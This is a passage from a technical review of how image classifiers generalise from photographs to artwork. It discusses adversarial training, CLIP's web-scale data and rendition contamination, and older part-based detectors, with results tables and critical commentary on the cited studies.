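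These figures make adversarial training look better than it is, because Chen and colleagues used only photographs that both versions of a network had classified correctly in their original form. On all ordinary test photographs, the adversarially trained ResNet-50 scored 57.9%, against 76.1% for the standard one.

Gavrikov and Keuper tested adversarially trained networks on real artwork. The table shows their results, in per cent, for ResNet-50s trained with different ℓ∞ budgets. The "under attack" column gives accuracy on photographs perturbed with a budget of 0.5/255.

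| Training budget | Shape bias | Photographs | Under attack | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 75.8 | 18.9 | 35.8 | 23.5 |
| 0.5/255 | 37 | 73.7 | 65.1 | 39.4 | 24.7 |
| 1/255 | 45 | 72.0 | 66.4 | 41.0 | 24.5 |
| 2/255 | 54 | 69.1 | 65.3 | 39.3 | 23.1 |
| 4/255 | 62 | 63.9 | 61.2 | 38.9 | 21.9 |
| 8/255 | 72 | 54.5 | 52.6 | 34.8 | 18.6 |

Accuracy on ImageNet-R rises by 5.2 points at a budget of 1/255 and falls at larger budgets. The best gain on ImageNet-Sketch is 1.2 points. Shape bias keeps rising with the budget, but the network with the highest shape bias is the least accurate on photographs, renditions and sketches. The pattern is similar with ℓ2 budgets, where the best gains are 3.2 points on ImageNet-R and 1.8 on ImageNet-Sketch.

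The gain at 1/255 counts as real by the standards of Taori and colleagues, because accuracy on renditions rose while accuracy on photographs fell. But AugMix raised ImageNet-R accuracy by about as much in the same study and ImageNet-Sketch accuracy by 4.4 points, with no loss on photographs. The results for large budgets fit Basart and colleagues' finding that an adversarially trained ResNet-50 got worse on ImageNet-R.

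It is not clear why sketches benefit so little. Chen and colleagues found that adversarial training made AlexNet's filters much smoother, which helps block pixel-level noise. Smooth filters might also weaken thin pen lines, but the researchers did not test this, and adversarial training did not make ResNet-50's filters smoother on average.

### When adversarial training makes a network less robust

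Adversarial training can increase a network's reliance on backgrounds. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, explain this with a simple linear model. Its "core" features determine the answer, while its "spurious" features only tend to accompany the core ones in the training data, as grass accompanies horses.

The model multiplies each feature in *X* by a weight in θ and adds up the results to predict a number *Y*. For this model, the worst perturbation has an exact effect on the squared error:

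max_{‖δ‖_p ≤ ε} (*Y* − ⟨*X* + δ, θ⟩)² = (|*Y* − ⟨*X*, θ⟩| + ε‖θ‖_q)², where 1/*p* + 1/*q* = 1.

An attack therefore adds ε‖θ‖_q to the size of the error, and adversarial training favours weights that keep this term small. Suppose the features "horse outline" and "grass" have equal values in all the training photographs. A model then makes the same predictions on them without an attack whether it puts all its weight on the outline or splits it between the two features. The table shows how much an attack adds to the error in each case. An ℓ1 budget limits the total size of the changes across all features.

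| Weights for outline and grass | ℓ1 budget | ℓ2 budget | ℓ∞ budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | ε | ε | ε |
| ½ and ½ | 0.50ε | 0.71ε | ε |

With an ℓ1 or ℓ2 budget, the attacker has to spread the budget over two features if the model also uses the grass, so adversarial training leads to the split weights. The model then does worse on a horse in a stable. With an ℓ∞ budget, the attacker can change both features by the full amount, so splitting the weights doesn't help. Using the spurious feature does help if it has a larger scale. If the grass values were three times as large, a weight of ⅓ on grass alone would give the same predictions, and an attack would add only ε/3.

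Moayeri and colleagues then tested 20 adversarially trained ResNets. On ImageNet-C, where noise and blur damage the object and its background equally, accuracy fell roughly in proportion to accuracy on ordinary photographs. It fell by more than that on ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of household objects taken at home against unusual backgrounds and from unusual angles. The researchers attribute the extra loss to objects appearing without their usual backgrounds, but the unusual angles also change how the objects look.

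Tests that change only the background support this explanation. ImageNet-9 places objects on backgrounds from either other images of the same class or random images. Random backgrounds reduced the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 by a relative 9.7%, and that of one trained with an ℓ2 budget of 5 by 18.9%. Nine of the ten networks trained with ℓ2 budgets had a larger gap in accuracy than the ordinary networks, but only five of the ten trained with ℓ∞ budgets did, which fits the theory's distinction between the two types of budget.

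The study did not include artwork, but Gavrikov and Keuper tested ResNet-50s from the same published collection. In their results, accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch is 0.31 to 0.34 times accuracy on photographs at every training budget. For ImageNet-R, the ratio rises from 0.47 without adversarial training to 0.64 at a budget of 8/255. Strongly trained networks are less accurate on artwork because they are less accurate overall, so the trade-off seen on ObjectNet does not appear for style, at least by this measure.

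Moayeri and colleagues also showed that a network can resist attack because of an irrelevant cue. They gave small photographs a red or green tint that usually matched the class. The more reliably the tint matched the class, the more accurate the networks were under attack, as long as the test images had the same tints.

### The effect of more training data

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* uses "adversarial" in a wider sense. It tests 36 models, trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images, on six kinds of altered or unusual image, including colour shifts, geometric patterns laid over the photograph, the corruptions of ImageNet-C, and ImageNet-R. None of the six is optimised against a particular network, so the results provide little evidence about the perturbations defined above.

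The study's measure is the attack success rate: of the images that a model classifies correctly at first, the share that it gets wrong after the change. ImageNet-R has no "before" images, so the researchers approximated the rate from accuracy on ImageNet-200:

attack success ≈ (Acc_ImageNet-200 − Acc_ImageNet-R) / Acc_ImageNet-200.

With the figures from Basart and colleagues for ResNet-50, this gives (92.1 − 36.1) / 92.1, or about 61%.

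The approximation misses images that go from wrong to right. Suppose a model classifies 80 of 100 photographs correctly, and after a change it gets 30 of those wrong but five of the others right. The true rate is 30/80, or 37.5%, while the formula gives 25/80, or about 31%. On 19 attacks for which both versions of each image existed, the formula's estimate was 3.1 points too low on average. The error for ImageNet-R could be larger and in either direction, since the two sets of images aren't matched.

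Averaged over the six kinds of image, the attack success rate was 3.2 points lower for models with ten times more training data and 13.4 points lower for models ten times larger. But larger models usually have more training data. Fitting both factors together reduced the effect of data to 0.5 points and that of model size only to 12.5. On ImageNet-R, the success rate fell most steeply with more data, possibly because very large collections already contain artwork, though that curve does not separate the effect of data from that of model size.

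A model can also be robust to style but fragile in other ways. Four CLIP models with the same architecture had attack success rates of 6% to 10% on ImageNet-R, but 62% to 79% on photographs covered with a dense pattern of polygons. Six people correctly named more than 93% of the photographs they saw with this pattern, although they had only ten easy classes to choose from.

The scaling study cites earlier work on small photographs in which resistance to optimised perturbations grew with data and model size. It levelled off near 90% accuracy, partly because some of the perturbed images also fooled people.

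### Adversarial fine-tuning of CLIP

CLIP recognises objects in many kinds of rendition, but small perturbations to an image easily mislead it. Earlier methods made it more resistant to them by fine-tuning it on perturbed ImageNet photographs with their class labels. Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, used a million captioned web images instead, to stay closer to CLIP's original training. Their method, AdvFLYP, perturbs a batch of images so that they no longer match their captions, then trains the image network to restore the match. Extra penalties keep the network's outputs close to those of the original CLIP and to its own outputs for unperturbed images.

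The table compares AdvFLYP with PMG-AFT, which fine-tunes on ImageNet. Each cell gives percentage accuracy on the original images, then on the same images perturbed with an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255. The model is ViT-B/32, a version of CLIP with larger patches than the ViT-B/16 that Huang and colleagues tested.

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
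| Original CLIP | 59.8 / 1.1 | 65.1 / 6.3 | 39.5 / 5.1 | 29.7 / 0.1 | 33.3 / 0.1 |
| PMG-AFT | 61.7 / 39.4 | 59.9 / 41.0 | 36.9 / 25.1 | 12.3 / 3.0 | 21.5 / 9.6 |
| AdvFLYP | 52.4 / 31.2 | 60.4 / 42.5 | 37.1 / 25.4 | 13.3 / 4.0 | 22.4 / 10.7 |

Both methods greatly improve accuracy on attacked artwork but slightly reduce it on unaltered artwork. AdvFLYP raised accuracy on perturbed renditions from 6.3% to 42.5%, but lowered it by 4.7 points on the original renditions and 2.4 points on the original sketches. A ResNet-50 trained with the same budget had improved on both original sets. CLIP may have had more accuracy to lose because it had already learned from artwork on the web.

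The losses on unusual photographs are much larger. With AdvFLYP, CLIP lost about a third of its accuracy on ObjectNet and more than half on ImageNet-A. This resembles the trade-off Moayeri and colleagues found, but Xing and colleagues did not test whether greater reliance on backgrounds caused the losses.

### Can one score stand in for the other?

A model's score under adversarial attack is a poor guide to its accuracy on artwork, and its ImageNet-A score is no better. The table shows five of the ResNet-50s that Gavrikov and Keuper tested, with all figures in per cent. The network in the last row was trained with an improved general recipe from the software library torchvision.

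| Training | Shape bias | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | Under attack | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 21 | 36.2 | 24.1 | 18.4 | 0.0 |
| Stylised images only | 81 | 40.2 | 30.1 | 12.3 | 2.4 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 52 | 46.8 | 32.6 | 40.4 | 3.9 |
| Adversarial, 1/255 | 45 | 41.0 | 24.5 | 66.4 | 2.2 |
| Improved recipe | 17 | 41.6 | 28.4 | 39.9 | 16.7 |

Artwork, adversarial attacks and ImageNet-A each have a different best-performing network. Compared with the standard network, the one trained only on stylised images does better on sketches but worse under attack, while the adversarially trained one does far better under attack but hardly better on sketches. Across all 48 networks, Gavrikov and Keuper found no correlation between accuracy under attack and results on most of their other tests.

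A classifier can have both kinds of robustness, though. Distorting the training images with DeepAugment and AugMix produced the best scores on artwork and more than doubled accuracy under attack, without adversarial training. That resistance may not hold against larger changes, because the test allowed changes of only half a brightness step.

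## Has training on web-scale data solved the problem?

CLIP recognises artwork far better than classifiers trained on ImageNet do. ViT-B/32, one of OpenAI's original CLIP models, scores 69.2% on ImageNet-R and 42.3% on ImageNet-Sketch, according to *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023). A standard ResNet-50 scores about 36% and 24%, although it is more accurate than ViT-B/32 on ordinary photographs.

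CLIP may recognise drawings because the features it learned from photographs also work for drawings, or because its training data included many drawings. In the second case, it could still fail on any style that is rare on the web.

### Five possible causes

CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways at once. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Alex Fang and colleagues tested five possible causes of its robustness:

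- the number of training images
- the kinds of training images
- learning from captions instead of class labels
- the wording of the captions that the user writes for each class
- the contrastive training goal, which pulls matching vectors together and pushes others apart.

To separate the effect of captions from that of images, researchers recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet photographs, which already had class labels. They then trained the same kind of image network on either the text or the labels. Both versions had about the same effective robustness (accuracy on shifted images beyond what ordinary accuracy predicts), and neither came close to OpenAI's CLIP. However, this was a weak test for artwork, because the network trained on the full text scored only 10.9% on ImageNet-R and 2.7% on ImageNet-Sketch, which leaves little room for a difference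 to show.

Fang and colleagues' other main experiment used almost 15 million captioned Flickr images. CLIP trained on these scored 37.9% on ImageNet and averaged 19.9% on the shifted tests. They then trained a network on the images alone and fine-tuned it on 1.7 million of them whose text contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class. This network scored 35.7% and 18.8%, almost as high as CLIP, without using a language model.

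Rewording the captions or training with a contrastive objective on ImageNet brought little or no effective robustness, and earlier work had already ruled out the number of images as the source of CLIP's advantage. The remaining explanation was the kinds of images CLIP was trained on. Fang and colleagues did not establish which kinds mattered, so the advantage could have come from more varied photographs or from artwork.

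### Removing the images most similar to the test

OpenAI has not released CLIP's training images, so Mayilvahanan and colleagues used LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images. Removing duplicates left about 200 million images. A CLIP model trained on these did nearly as well as one trained on the full collection.

About 3.1% of the drawings in ImageNet-Sketch had a near-duplicate in LAION-400M, while only 0.04% had one in ImageNet's training set. CLIP's accuracy was 35% on the drawings with the least similar matches and up to 69% on those with duplicates. This doesn't prove that the matches caused the higher accuracy, because a typical drawing of a teapot may be easy to recognise and also resemble many other drawings.

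The researchers therefore removed the close matches and retrained CLIP. They measured the similarity *s* of two images by the cosine of the angle between their CLIP vectors. For each test image *t*, they deleted every web image *x* for which

*s*(*t*, *x*) > max_z *s*(*t*, *z*), with *z* ranging over ImageNet's training images.

The remaining web images were no more similar to any test image than ImageNet's photographs were. This rule removes much more than near-duplicates. For ImageNet-Sketch, it deleted 8.3 million images, about 4% of the collection.

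Accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch fell only from 50.2% to 44.8%. A model trained on ImageNet with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs would score about 14% on the sketches. Applying the same rule to ImageNet-R reduced accuracy there from 72.9% to 69.5%. The researchers concluded that highly similar images explain only a small part of CLIP's performance.

The pruning still left much artwork in the training data. If the test contained a sketch of a dog, the rule might remove similar sketches of dogs but leave sketches of cats and teapots. Mayilvahanan and colleagues pointed this out and asked whether CLIP could combine photographs of dogs with sketches of cats to recognise a sketched dog. They did not try to remove all sketches, because that would require a reliable way to find them.

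### Removing the whole rendition domain

For *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) built such a filter to measure the effect of domain contamination. Training data is contaminated in this sense when it includes images from the domain that is meant to be unseen at test time, even if it includes none of the test images themselves.

They proceeded as follows:

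1. One researcher sorted 19,000 random LAION images by hand into natural images, renditions and ambiguous cases. Images with fine-grained texture counted as natural, including high-quality computer renders, while those with flat or simplified texture counted as renditions. Collages, images made up mainly of text and tattoos on a clearly visible arm were among the ambiguous cases.
2. The team trained several classifiers on 13,000 of these images, and chose one for finding natural images and another for finding renditions.
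3. They set each classifier's threshold so that 98% of the images it selected from a separate validation set really belonged to the class. This share is called precision.
4. They ran both classifiers over the 200 million LAION images. This produced LAION-Natural, with about 57 million images, and LAION-Rendition, with about 16 million. They left out the other 64%.
5. They used the same classifiers to remove doubtful images from the standard test sets.

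The strict threshold selected only 41% of the natural images and 35% of the renditions in the validation set, and it still left some errors. On another set of hand-labelled images, the natural-image classifier had a precision of 95%. If its precision on LAION was between 95% and 98%, one to three million of the 57 million images in LAION-Natural were not clearly natural, and some may have been artwork.

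Mayilvahanan and colleagues then trained CLIP from scratch on different sets of about 57 million images. The table shows top-1 accuracy in per cent, averaged over five natural-image tests and seven rendition tests (ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and the five DomainNet domains other than photographs).

| Training images | Natural, original tests | Renditions, original tests | Natural, cleaned tests | Renditions, cleaned tests |
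|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 36.9 | 22.0 | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| Random web sample | 37.6 | 40.7 | 37.0 | 39.6 |
| Natural images, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 37.3 | 40.5 | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| Natural images, with 16 million replaced by renditions | 36.9 | 41.5 | 38.6 | 42.1 |

On the cleaned rendition tests, CLIP scored 17.81% after training on natural images alone and 39.58% after training on the random web sample. The model trained only on natural images scored 2.7 points higher on the cleaned natural tests, so its poor score on renditions is not due to being a worse classifier overall.

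Artwork in the training data is the most likely cause of the difference. The random sample also contained many ambiguous images, which could have helped, but replacing 13 million natural images with clear renditions had almost the same effect as using the random sample, without adding ambiguous images.

These results change how to interpret the 2023 experiment. The researchers ran their classifiers on its most heavily pruned training set and found that at least 6.4% of the images, about 12 million, were still renditions. The 2023 model had therefore scored well on sketches after training on millions of other artworks.

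The 2024 paper concludes that web-scale training "merely creates the illusion" of generalising to unseen domains. That is slightly too strong, because the model trained only on natural images still scored far above chance on tests with 200 to 1,000 classes. Some of what it learned from photographs carried over to artwork, though less than CLIP's usual scores suggest.

### Art among the photographs, and photographs among the art

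The researchers also labelled 1,000 images from each of the standard test sets by hand. The table shows how many they put in each group for some of these sets.

| Test set | Natural | Rendition | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 934 | 16 | 50 |
| DomainNet photographs | 836 | 111 | 53 |
| ImageNet-R | 22 | 859 | 119 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 49 | 937 | 14 |
| DomainNet paintings | 101 | 795 | 104 |
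| DomainNet clip art | 48 | 933 | 19 |
| DomainNet infographics | 134 | 720 | 146 |
| DomainNet doodles | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |

About one in ten DomainNet "paintings" is a natural image, and about one in nine DomainNet "photographs" is a rendition. A model that recognises only photographs can therefore get some of the painting test right, which partly explains why the natural-only CLIP's score fell from 22.0% on the original rendition tests to 17.8% on the cleaned ones. The cleaning also removed ambiguous images and some richly textured artwork, which are probably easier for such a model than flat drawings.

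Hand labels are a better guide to these errors than the automatic estimates. At its default settings, the automatic sorting classed 9.8% of ImageNet-R as natural, while hand labelling classed 2.2% as natural. Photographs of toys and sculptures in ImageNet-R may explain some of the difference.

ImageNet's training set contains some artwork too. The classifiers labelled at least 0.4% of its 1.28 million images as renditions, and 1.2% at the default settings, or roughly 5,000 to 15,000 images. In LAION, the share was between 7.9% and 13.9%. Training ResNet-50s on only about a million of ImageNet's clearest natural images hardly changed their accuracy on any test. Older results for networks trained on ImageNet are therefore still a fair measure of how well they generalise from photographs to art.

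### Mixing photographs and artworks

Replacing 16 million natural images with renditions raised accuracy on the cleaned rendition tests by 24.3 points and lowered it on the natural tests by 1.1 points, which is a very good trade-off for a general classifier.

The best proportion is less clear, because the paper contradicts itself. The text recommends between one and three natural images per rendition, but the caption of the results figure recommends between one and three renditions per natural image. Only an equal mix falls within both ranges. The recommendation also treats natural images and renditions as equally important, so someone whose archive is mostly photographs might prefer a different mix.

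In another experiment, the researchers kept each model's number of natural images fixed and gradually added renditions. Models that started with more natural images needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on artwork. CLIP therefore learns something useful about drawings from photographs, but a few renditions helped more than a much larger number of additional photographs.

### How far the result extends

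All the CLIP models in the 2024 study used ViT-B/32, a fairly small architecture, and were trained on at most 57 million images, about a seventh as many as the original CLIP. The researchers expect the same result at larger scales because the relative loss in accuracy was stable as they increased the training set from 4 million to 57 million images. Throughout that range, the natural-only model had about 40% of the web-trained model's accuracy on most of the rendition tests. This is good evidence that a moderate increase in photographs won't close the gap, but it doesn't rule out a change at a much larger scale or with a different architecture.

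Under the texture rule used to define renditions, a highly detailed oil painting may count as natural or ambiguous, so the study measures generalisation to pictures with simplified texture more than to art in general. The cleaned tests also keep only the images that were easiest for the classifiers to identify, including 15,847 of the 30,000 in ImageNet-R. Still, the main finding doesn't depend on the cleaning, because the web-trained model was also 18.7 points ahead on the original rendition tests.

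The researchers did not control which objects appeared in each training set. If some objects are drawn more often than photographed, removing the drawings also removes most examples of those objects. Part of the lost accuracy could come from unfamiliar objects instead of unfamiliar styles. The high scores on natural images make this unlikely to be the whole explanation, but those tests don't cover every DomainNet class equally well.

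### Is exposure to many styles a solution?

If the web contains plenty of examples of a style, training on them solves most of the practical problem. A museum labelling its drawings, for example, has little reason to care whether a classifier learned from photographs or from other drawings. ImageNet-R then measures how many familiar styles a web-trained model can handle, and no longer tests how the model responds to an unseen style.

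But Hall and colleagues' objection to training on every style still applies, so a model that has learned many styles is enough only if it can also handle new ones. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) tested this by training CLIP on controlled mixtures of images. In their main experiments, they combined the captioned ImageNet photographs from Fang and colleagues with photographs and artwork from DomainNet. They kept the training sets similar in size and always tested on the same classes.

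The table shows accuracy on sketches of those classes. Every model was trained on photographs of the classes, but only the last was also trained on sketches.

| Artwork in the training data | Accuracy on sketches (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 19.5 |
| Sketches of other classes that were possible answers in the test | 19.2 |
| Sketches of classes that were not possible answers | 27.1 |
| Four other styles, no sketches | 30.1 |
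| Four other styles, and sketches of other possible answers | 28.1 |
| Four other styles, and sketches of classes that were not possible answers | 36.9 |
| Four other styles, and sketches that included the tested classes | 44.3 |

Training on clip art, paintings, infographics and doodles, but no sketches, raised accuracy on sketches from 19.5% to 30.1%. This closed about 43% of the gap to the last model in the table. Training on many styles therefore helps with a new style, but considerably less than training on examples of that style.

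Adding some sketches to the training data made no difference or slightly reduced accuracy. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model had learned a shortcut. For example, if the training data includes sketches of cats but not of dogs, the model may learn that a sketch is likely to show a cat, and then call a sketched dog a cat. Sketches of objects that were not possible answers could not cause this mistake, and adding them raised accuracy by about eight points. These sketches came from ImageNet-Sketch instead of DomainNet, so differences between the collections may also have contributed to the gain.

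Kempf and colleagues suggest that compositional generalisation, the ability to combine a known object with a known style, could explain the 2023 pruning experiment. The model in that experiment had seen photographs of the test objects and millions of drawings of other things, which is similar to the 36.9% condition in the table. This explanation would reconcile the two studies by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, because CLIP could do well without training on close matches to the test images and still depend on having seen artwork. Kempf and colleagues say that ruling out other explanations would take further work.

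Kempf and colleagues' results also qualify the earlier finding about captions. Classifiers trained on labels became more robust as their training data included more styles, but CLIP consistently did better. The researchers think the richer captions it was trained on may be responsible.

### When a familiar style is not enough

Quick doodles were the clearest failure. After training on doodles of some classes and four other styles of all classes, CLIP correctly named 50.7% of doodles from the classes with doodles in the training data, but only 1.7% from the other classes. Many doodles were therefore recognisable, but the model could rarely use what it had learned from other styles to recognise doodles of the other classes.

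Kempf and colleagues first suspected that captions mentioning the style had led CLIP to represent doodles separately from other pictures. They retrained it with captions that named only the object. This brought the doodles' vectors closer to those of other images, but accuracy on the unseen classes fell to 0.7%.

They then compared the internal units that contributed most to the model's predictions for the same class in different styles. Doodles shared fewer of these units with other styles, and the connections between the units were also less similar. The model seems to process doodles partly by a separate route, which would explain why learning to recognise painted dogs does not help it recognise doodled ones. But this evidence is correlational, and it comes from one unusual style and from training sets of roughly half a million to 10 million images.

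Fine-tuning also leaves many difficult images misclassified. *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (Teterwak, Saito and colleagues, 2024) studies domain generalisation methods that start from CLIP. A CLIP model trained on LAION-400M averages 97.0% on PACS with no further training, compared with about 86% for a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on the PACS styles not used for testing. High scores on this benchmark may therefore come from the pretrained model rather than the domain generalisation method.

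To separate the two, Teterwak and colleagues measured how well each test image matched the caption for its correct class before fine-tuning, using the cosine similarity between the image and caption vectors. They split the images at a similarity of 0.21. They discarded images below 0.15, which often had wrong labels, and those above 0.4, which often contained the object's name in writing. The table shows percentage accuracy on DomainNet and PACS.

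| Training after CLIP | DomainNet, well matched | DomainNet, poorly matched | PACS, well matched | PACS, poorly matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.9 | 26.3 | 98.5 | 81.4 |
| Plain training on the other styles | 63.1 | 22.3 | 87.1 | 76.9 |
| CLIPood, which stays close to the original CLIP | 78.9 | 33.9 | 97.7 | 87.2 |
| Training that includes the test style | 81.6 | 48.8 | 97.8 | 92.9 |

On well-matched images, CLIPood came close to the model trained on the test style, but it was 14.9 points behind on the poorly matched DomainNet images. Plain fine-tuning made CLIP worse on both groups, which suggests that it lost useful features.

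A poor match does not show that a style was missing from CLIP's training data. The score measures almost the same thing as CLIP's ability to classify the image, so it identifies failures without explaining them. Some poorly matched images are hard even for a model trained on the test style. Its accuracy was 32.8 points lower on the poorly matched DomainNet images than on the well-matched ones, while CLIPood's was 45.0 points lower. Teterwak and colleagues found that small objects tended to have lower scores, so a crowded scene may be a problem in any style. Even so, training on the test style improved CLIP's accuracy on the poorly matched DomainNet images by 22.5 points, about three times CLIPood's gain from training on other styles.

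## Did early models of parts and their arrangement recognise artwork better?

Before researchers could train models on millions of artworks from the web, they tried to make models that needed fewer examples by building the arrangement of an object's parts into the program. These part-based models explicitly represent an object's parts and, usually, how they are arranged. Appearance-based models instead rely on local patterns of colour, texture and edges, and take little or no account of where those patterns are.

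In most tests from 2013 to 2016, part-based models lost less accuracy on artwork than older appearance-based methods. It is much less certain that modelling the arrangement of parts was the reason. Neural networks soon surpassed these models at finding people in paintings.

### The deformable part model

Felzenszwalb, Girshick and colleagues described the best-known early part-based detector, the deformable part model, in *Object Detection with Discriminatively Trained Part Based Models*. The model uses HOG features (histograms of oriented gradients), which record how strongly the brightness changes in each direction within each small cell of an image. An earlier detector by Dalal and Triggs compared these features with a single rigid template of the whole object. The deformable part model keeps a coarse template of this kind, called the root, and adds smaller part templates at twice the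 resolution. In a model of a face, the root might capture the outline, and the parts the eyes, nose and mouth.

Each part has a usual position relative to the root. It can move away from that position, but the model then subtracts a penalty from the score:

score(*p*₀, …, *p*_n) = Σ *F*_i · φ(*p*_i) − Σ *d*_i · (dx_i, dy_i, dx_i², dy_i²) + *b*.

The first sum covers the root (*i* = 0) and the *n* parts, and the second covers only the parts. *F*_i is a template, φ(*p*_i) is the HOG features at position *p*_i, and dx_i and dy_i are the part's horizontal and vertical displacement. The four weights in *d*_i set the penalty for moving that part. The constant *b* makes scores from different models comparable.

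For each position of the root, the program looks for the best position of each part. Suppose a caricaturist has drawn the mouth too low on a face, and the penalty is 0.1 times the squared displacement. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Position of the mouth template | Match | Penalty | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual position, where there is only blank skin | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
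| On a mouth drawn 3 cells too low | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| On a mouth drawn 4 cells too low | 1.2 | 1.6 | −0.4 |

The model would move its mouth template down to match a mouth that was three cells lower, but not one that was four cells lower. With the mouth four cells lower, the template would stay on blank skin, and the face's score would lose most of the mouth's contribution.

The penalty depends only on each part's position relative to the root, so the program can place each part separately, which makes the search fast. But the model doesn't directly penalise the distance between two parts. If both eyes are slightly too far out, it adds two small penalties but none for the wide gap between them.

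Training requires only a box around each object. The program estimates where the parts are, adjusts the templates and penalties to fit, and repeats both steps. The resulting parts may be ones that a person wouldn't name, such as half a face. A class can also have several models for different views. In one example, bicycles have separate side and front models, and the side model can deform enough to match a bicycle doing a wheelie.

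### A graph that links every pair of parts

*Learning Graphs to Model Visual Objects across Different Depictive Styles* (Wu, Cai and Hall, 2014) presented a part-based model that the Bath group designed specifically for artwork. The model is a graph, which in mathematics means a set of points joined by links. It links each of its eight parts to all the others, so it compares the distance and angle between the two eyes.

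The model also learns how much weight to give each part and each link between parts. A person's head gets more weight than the arms, for example, because a program can easily confuse arms with an animal's forelegs. The link between head and shoulder should get more weight than the link between the two arms, because arms can move freely.

The other new feature is that each part has two appearance labels, which are alternative templates for the same part. To create them, the program sorts the training examples of a part into two groups by similarity. With a mixture of photographs and artwork, one group might contain photographed eyes and the other drawn ones. When the program examines a new image, it uses whichever label fits better. The full score is

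*S* = Σ β_i max_k *s*(*a*_ik, *a*′_i) + Σ β_ij *t*(*b*_ij, *b*′_ij).

Here *a*_ik is label *k* of part *i*, and *a*′_i describes the image patch matched to that part. The expected distance and direction from part *i* to part *j* is *b*_ij, and *b*′_ij is the distance and direction found in the image. The functions *s* and *t* measure similarity, and the β values are the learned weights. There are eight weights for the parts and 56 for the links, with a separate weight for each direction of a link.

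Checking every possible match would take too long, so the program keeps ten likely positions for each part and searches among those. Even so, it took about five minutes per image. Training also depends on the older method, the deformable part model, which Wu and colleagues used to locate the eight parts in the training images.

### Photo-Art-50

Cai, Corradi and colleagues (2015) compared these models with several others in *The Cross-Depiction Problem*, an earlier version of the study by Hall and colleagues. They used Photo-Art-50, a collection of 50 classes, such as horses, teapots and headphones, with 90 to 138 images each. About half of the images are photographs. The group had searched the web for terms such as "horse cartoon" and "horse child drawing" to cover many kinds of art.

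Most of the appearance-based methods were "bags of words". Such a method sorts small image patches into 1,000 types, called visual words, and counts how often each type occurs. A simple classifier then chooses a class from the counts. Either HOG or SIFT describes each patch by the directions of its brightness changes. Fisher vectors replace the counts with more detailed statistics.

Cai and colleagues also tested features from a convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet, apparently AlexNet, with a simple classifier on top. They trained every method on 30 images per class and averaged its accuracy over five random selections. The last column of the table, the difference between the two before it, shows how much accuracy on art a method loses when trained on photographs instead of art.

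| Method | Photos → photos (%) | Photos → art (%) | Art → art (%) | Loss on art from training on photos (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words, SIFT | 84 | 44 | 74 | 30 |
| Bag of words, HOG | 72 | 29 | 55 | 26 |
| Fisher vectors, SIFT | 87 | 47 | 77 | 30 |
| Deformable part model | 88 | 68 | 83 | 15 |
| Graph with two labels per part | 85 | 83 | 89 | 6 |
| AlexNet features | 97 | 73 | 89 | 16 |

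When the test images changed from photographs to art, the SIFT bag of words lost 40 points, the deformable part model lost 20 and the graph lost only two. AlexNet features lost 24 points but were still more accurate on art than the deformable part model. The two handled an unfamiliar style about equally well by the measure in the last column.

The graph's loss of only two points on art partly reflects its weak result on photographs. Training it on a mixture of photographs and art raised its accuracy on photographs from 85% to 90%, even though the mixture contained fewer photographs. The same change made the other methods in the table slightly less accurate on photographs. Measured against that 90%, the photo-trained graph's 83% on art is a loss of seven points, which is still the smallest of any method here. Its accuracy on art is also ten points higher than that of AlexNet features.

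### The graph in detection

Cai and colleagues conclude that every method they tested except the graph performs worse when it moves from photographs to art. Their detection results contradict this. The table gives mean average precision, which is average precision (AP) averaged over the 50 classes, on a scale from 0 to 100. The "adapted" model is a deformable part model that retrains on some of the test images.

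| Training → test | Deformable part model | Adapted part model | Graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photos → photos | 96 | – | 89 |
| Art → art | 84 | – | 88 |
| Art → photos | 80 | 84 | 85 |
| Photos → art | 73 | 78 | 71 |

The graph model's score fell from 89 to 71, slightly below that of the ordinary deformable part model. Cai and colleagues treat that difference as too small to be meaningful, and they acknowledge when discussing the detection results that both models dropped significantly.

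The graph may do better in classification than in detection because classification is easier. Each image shows one of 50 objects, and the program only has to score the right class above the other 49. If art lowers all 50 scores by a similar amount, the answer doesn't change. In detection, the program must also place the box correctly, and its scores must be comparable across images. The claim that the graph is immune to changes of style therefore holds only for classification on one collection.

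### Do artworks vary more than photographs?

Cai and colleagues suggest that photographs vary less in their pixel values than artworks do, so a model trained only on photographs fits too narrow a range. To test this, they scaled the pictures to 256 by 256 pixels and calculated the largest eigenvalue of each group's covariance matrix, which is the variance in the direction in which the group's pictures differ most.

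The reported variation is 2.65 × 10⁶ for photographs and 3.42 × 10³ for artworks, so by these figures photographs vary about 775 times more. The paper nevertheless concludes that artworks vary about 1,000 times more.

Swapping the two numbers would make them consistent with the conclusion, but they would still be implausible. If pixel values run from 0 to 255, the smaller number means the pictures in that group typically differed in average brightness by less than a quarter of one level. If they run from 0 to 1, no collection of images this size could reach the larger number. The two calculations may have used different scales.

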